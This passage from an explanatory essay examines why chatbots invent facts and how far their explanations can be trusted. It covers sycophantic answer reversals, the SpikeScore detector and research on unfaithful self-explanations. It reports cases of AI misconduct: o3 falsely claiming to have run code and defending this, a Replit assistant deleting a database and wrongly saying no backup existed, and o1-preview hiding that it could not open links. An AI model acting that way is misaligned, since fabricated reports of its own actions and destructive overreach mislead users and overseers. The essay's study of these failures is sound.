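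Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, after the user gave a confident opinion. On these problems, a changed answer was, if anything, a sign that the original had been right. In one trial, it correctly traced 54 rounds of the program. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong number. ChatGPT similarly told the newsletter writer that it had now read the essay.

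A user can therefore learn more from any evidence the chatbot gives when it changes its answer than from the change itself. For an invented broadcast, a link to the programme's episode list would serve the same purpose as a written calculation, because the user could open it and check.

Who is complaining may matter too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often don't object to false statements, even ones they can identify as false when asked to check, and that they object less when a statement is attributed to a textbook than to a friend. Charley said that he was the author, which gave his denial authority. An impostor who denied one of Charley's real appearances might have got the same apology. Someone could test this by choosing authors whose interviews a model already describes correctly, falsely denying half of those interviews, and counting the apologies.

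### When a model wavers, and when it doesn't

A model might waver more over a long conversation when its first answer was false, even if a single reversal means little. Deng, Fang and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called SpikeScore in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (January 2026).

They asked a model a question and then continued the conversation to 20 answers, with follow-up prompts that fitted what had come before. After each answer, a small program read the model's internal state and gave a score S between 0 and 1 for how likely that answer was to be false. They had trained this program on answers that already carried a true or false label. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the resulting series:

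SpikeScore = the largest value of |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

If three successive scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give zero, because the change is steady. The measure therefore detects sudden swings but not a gradual rise in doubt.

Deng and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high when the first answer was false. They trained the scoring program on each of six question sets in turn and tested it on the other five, and the result held each time. In one example they examined closely, the spikes occurred where the model contradicted itself. They also report that SpikeScore beat other detectors on unfamiliar subjects in four small open models.

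The scores also varied more after false answers, so one conversation's score may not show whether an answer was false, even though the averages differed twofold. The six sets covered subjects such as trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension, but none was devoted to living people's public statements. Ordinary users can't calculate SpikeScore for Gemini or ChatGPT because it requires access to the model's internal state. They can notice contradictions in the text, but Charley reports none before his denial, and until then the invented appearances only became more detailed.

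Some models defend their inventions instead, so a chatbot's persistence under questioning doesn't show that its claim is true. In 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, such as running code, and justified these claims at length when users confronted it. Similarly, ChatGPT insisted to the podcaster in the forum thread described earlier that he had uploaded an episode when he hadn't.

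Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 wrong previous answers to 21 arithmetic problems. When users disputed an answer, the model defended it more often if it came with a full derivation containing one wrong step than if it was only a number. Even with the derivation, the model corrected the error in 57 and 38 per cent of replies to two kinds of dispute. A chatbot might likewise be more likely to defend an invented interview that has a programme, a date and a quotation, though nobody appears to have tested this.

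### Whether models can explain their mistakes

Gemini told Charley that his interviews came from "a phenomenon in AI called hallucination". This was correct, but it names the type of error without giving a cause. A chatbot can produce the same sentence after any false answer, or after a true one that the user has denied. Gemini could have learned the sentence from thousands of articles about chatbots, and nothing in it depends on what happened when Gemini wrote about *Rear Vision*.

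A chatbot's explanation of its own error may be wrong even when it is specific. In *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), Benj Edwards of Ars Technica describes a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a working database. The user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore an earlier version. The assistant said that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. Edwards also describes how xAI's chatbot Grok gave several conflicting reasons for its own brief suspension. A model's weights don't contain the reason a company suspended it, so Grok needed outside information to answer.

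A model's explanation of its own judgement may be unreliable even though the relevant information is at least somewhere inside the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing a writer's age, then told each model the truth and asked it to explain its reasoning. Of 603 explanations, only 4 blamed the text or the set-up. One model began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. The similar wording supports only part of that conclusion, because a polite explanation in a familiar style could still be accurate.

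*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why reading more transcripts won't show whether a model's explanation draws on the information that produced its answer. When a model explains an answer, it runs a new calculation on a prompt that now includes the answer. The model may use the original information in that calculation, or it may generate a plausible story from the words alone. Suppose researchers know that a hint in the prompt changed an answer, but the explanation doesn't mention the hint. The model may not have used the hint in the second calculation, or it may have used it without naming it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the calculation itself.

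The 2025 Anthropic study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how a familiar name can stop a model from declining to answer, also compared a model's explanation of simple addition with its internal computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers found that one path inside the model had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had described a method common in its training text instead of the one it used.

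Other evidence is more favourable to self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps a separate model predict what it will do on other questions. Models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from models' access to their own written reasoning, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also showed the advantage. So a model's account of itself can contain some information that an outsider lacks.

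Still, the explanation Charley received, "I hallucinated", is almost no help in predicting Gemini's next answer. An explanation such as "I assumed that an author with a new book had given interviews" would at least be testable, because someone could check whether Gemini also invents interviews for other authors with new books. Li and Shi's test of models' reports about what they know is discouraging, because the reports mostly tracked how famous a name was.

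Training may eventually make such explanations more reliable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model can learn to describe its internal workings, and whether it then does so better than a different model trained to describe them. For now, a chatbot's explanation is at best a hypothesis that the user has to check elsewhere.

### Error, indifference or deception

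When a chatbot such as Gemini calls its invention a mistake, the word suggests that it tried to tell the truth and failed. But some philosophers think that chatbots don't try to tell the truth, and many users say that chatbots lie.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that patients who confabulate believe their false accounts, so *error without awareness* is the description closest to the medical meaning of the term. Healthy people do something similar. In 1977 research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people gave plausible but incorrect reasons for preferring one item to another. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a paper on the ethics of assertion, separates honest false statements from lies and asks when the speaker must retract them. Lawyers in the United States, for example, have a professional duty to correct a false statement of important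 fact to a court. Gemini retracted its claims about Charley only in his chat, so another user could have received the same claims later.

To support this description, researchers would need to show that the model had no usable indication that its statement was false. The familiarity signals fit the description quite well, because if a known name suppresses the usual refusal, the model can invent an interview without any internal sign that it is false. But the models in Brzezinka's experiment that never declined still carried a familiarity signal, so "without awareness" can't mean that the network contained no trace of the problem.

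Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that chatbots are indifferent to truth. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The relevant test is whether the answer would have been different if the facts had been. If Gemini wrote about Charley's week without searching, its answer would have been the same whether he spent the whole week on Radio National or stayed at home, because no information about that week could have reached the model.

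Indifference therefore describes this answer well, but the whole system less well. Models answer many questions correctly because the training text was correct, and they decline some questions when a name is unfamiliar. That familiarity signal is related, if only crudely, to whether the model has the facts. Anyone who thinks chatbots are always indifferent would have to explain why post-training can make them decline more often on subjects they have less information about. They could reply that post-training only rewards a different kind of output, but then their claim is about what the system lacks inside, and comparing its answers with the facts can't test that.

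A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, described a study ChatGPT had invented, which supposedly showed that tweets bring a paper 9 per cent more citations. ChatGPT later apologised and called this a mistake. The contributor argued that a person who said this would have turned mere bullshit into a bald-faced lie, since nobody accidentally describes the results of a study that doesn't exist. He thought accusing software of wilful lying was a different matter.

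A charge of *deception* requires the most evidence. Anthropic's research on honesty and lie detection looks at models that generate statements they believe to be false. Researchers would need to show that the model represented the statement as false while producing it, and to show intentional deception, they would also need evidence that misleading the user served some goal. A weak familiarity signal doesn't meet even the first requirement, because a model can have few facts about an author without representing an interview with him as invented. GPT-4 rejected many of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately, but this isn't enough either, because it may not have used that knowledge while writing the original answer.

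A model's written reasoning can provide better evidence. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* (2024) reports that OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. Its reasoning included a statement that it couldn't open web addresses, but it continued without telling the user. That is much closer to deception than anything in Charley's account, which includes no record of Gemini's reasoning. It still doesn't show a wish to deceive, because a model trained to satisfy requests might ignore this obstacle for the same reason it ignores other gaps.

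Marcus says language models don't really lie, because they don't really have intentions. Other commentators use the word anyway. Zvi applies it to o3's inventions in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, and the programmer Simon Willison defends it as a warning in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023). Willison agrees that these systems have no opinions or sense of self, but he thinks making sure new users know they will be misled is more urgent than using the right verb.

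The word "lie" works well as a warning, but people question liars in the hope of a confession, and a chatbot will readily produce one, with reasons, whether or not there is anything to confess.
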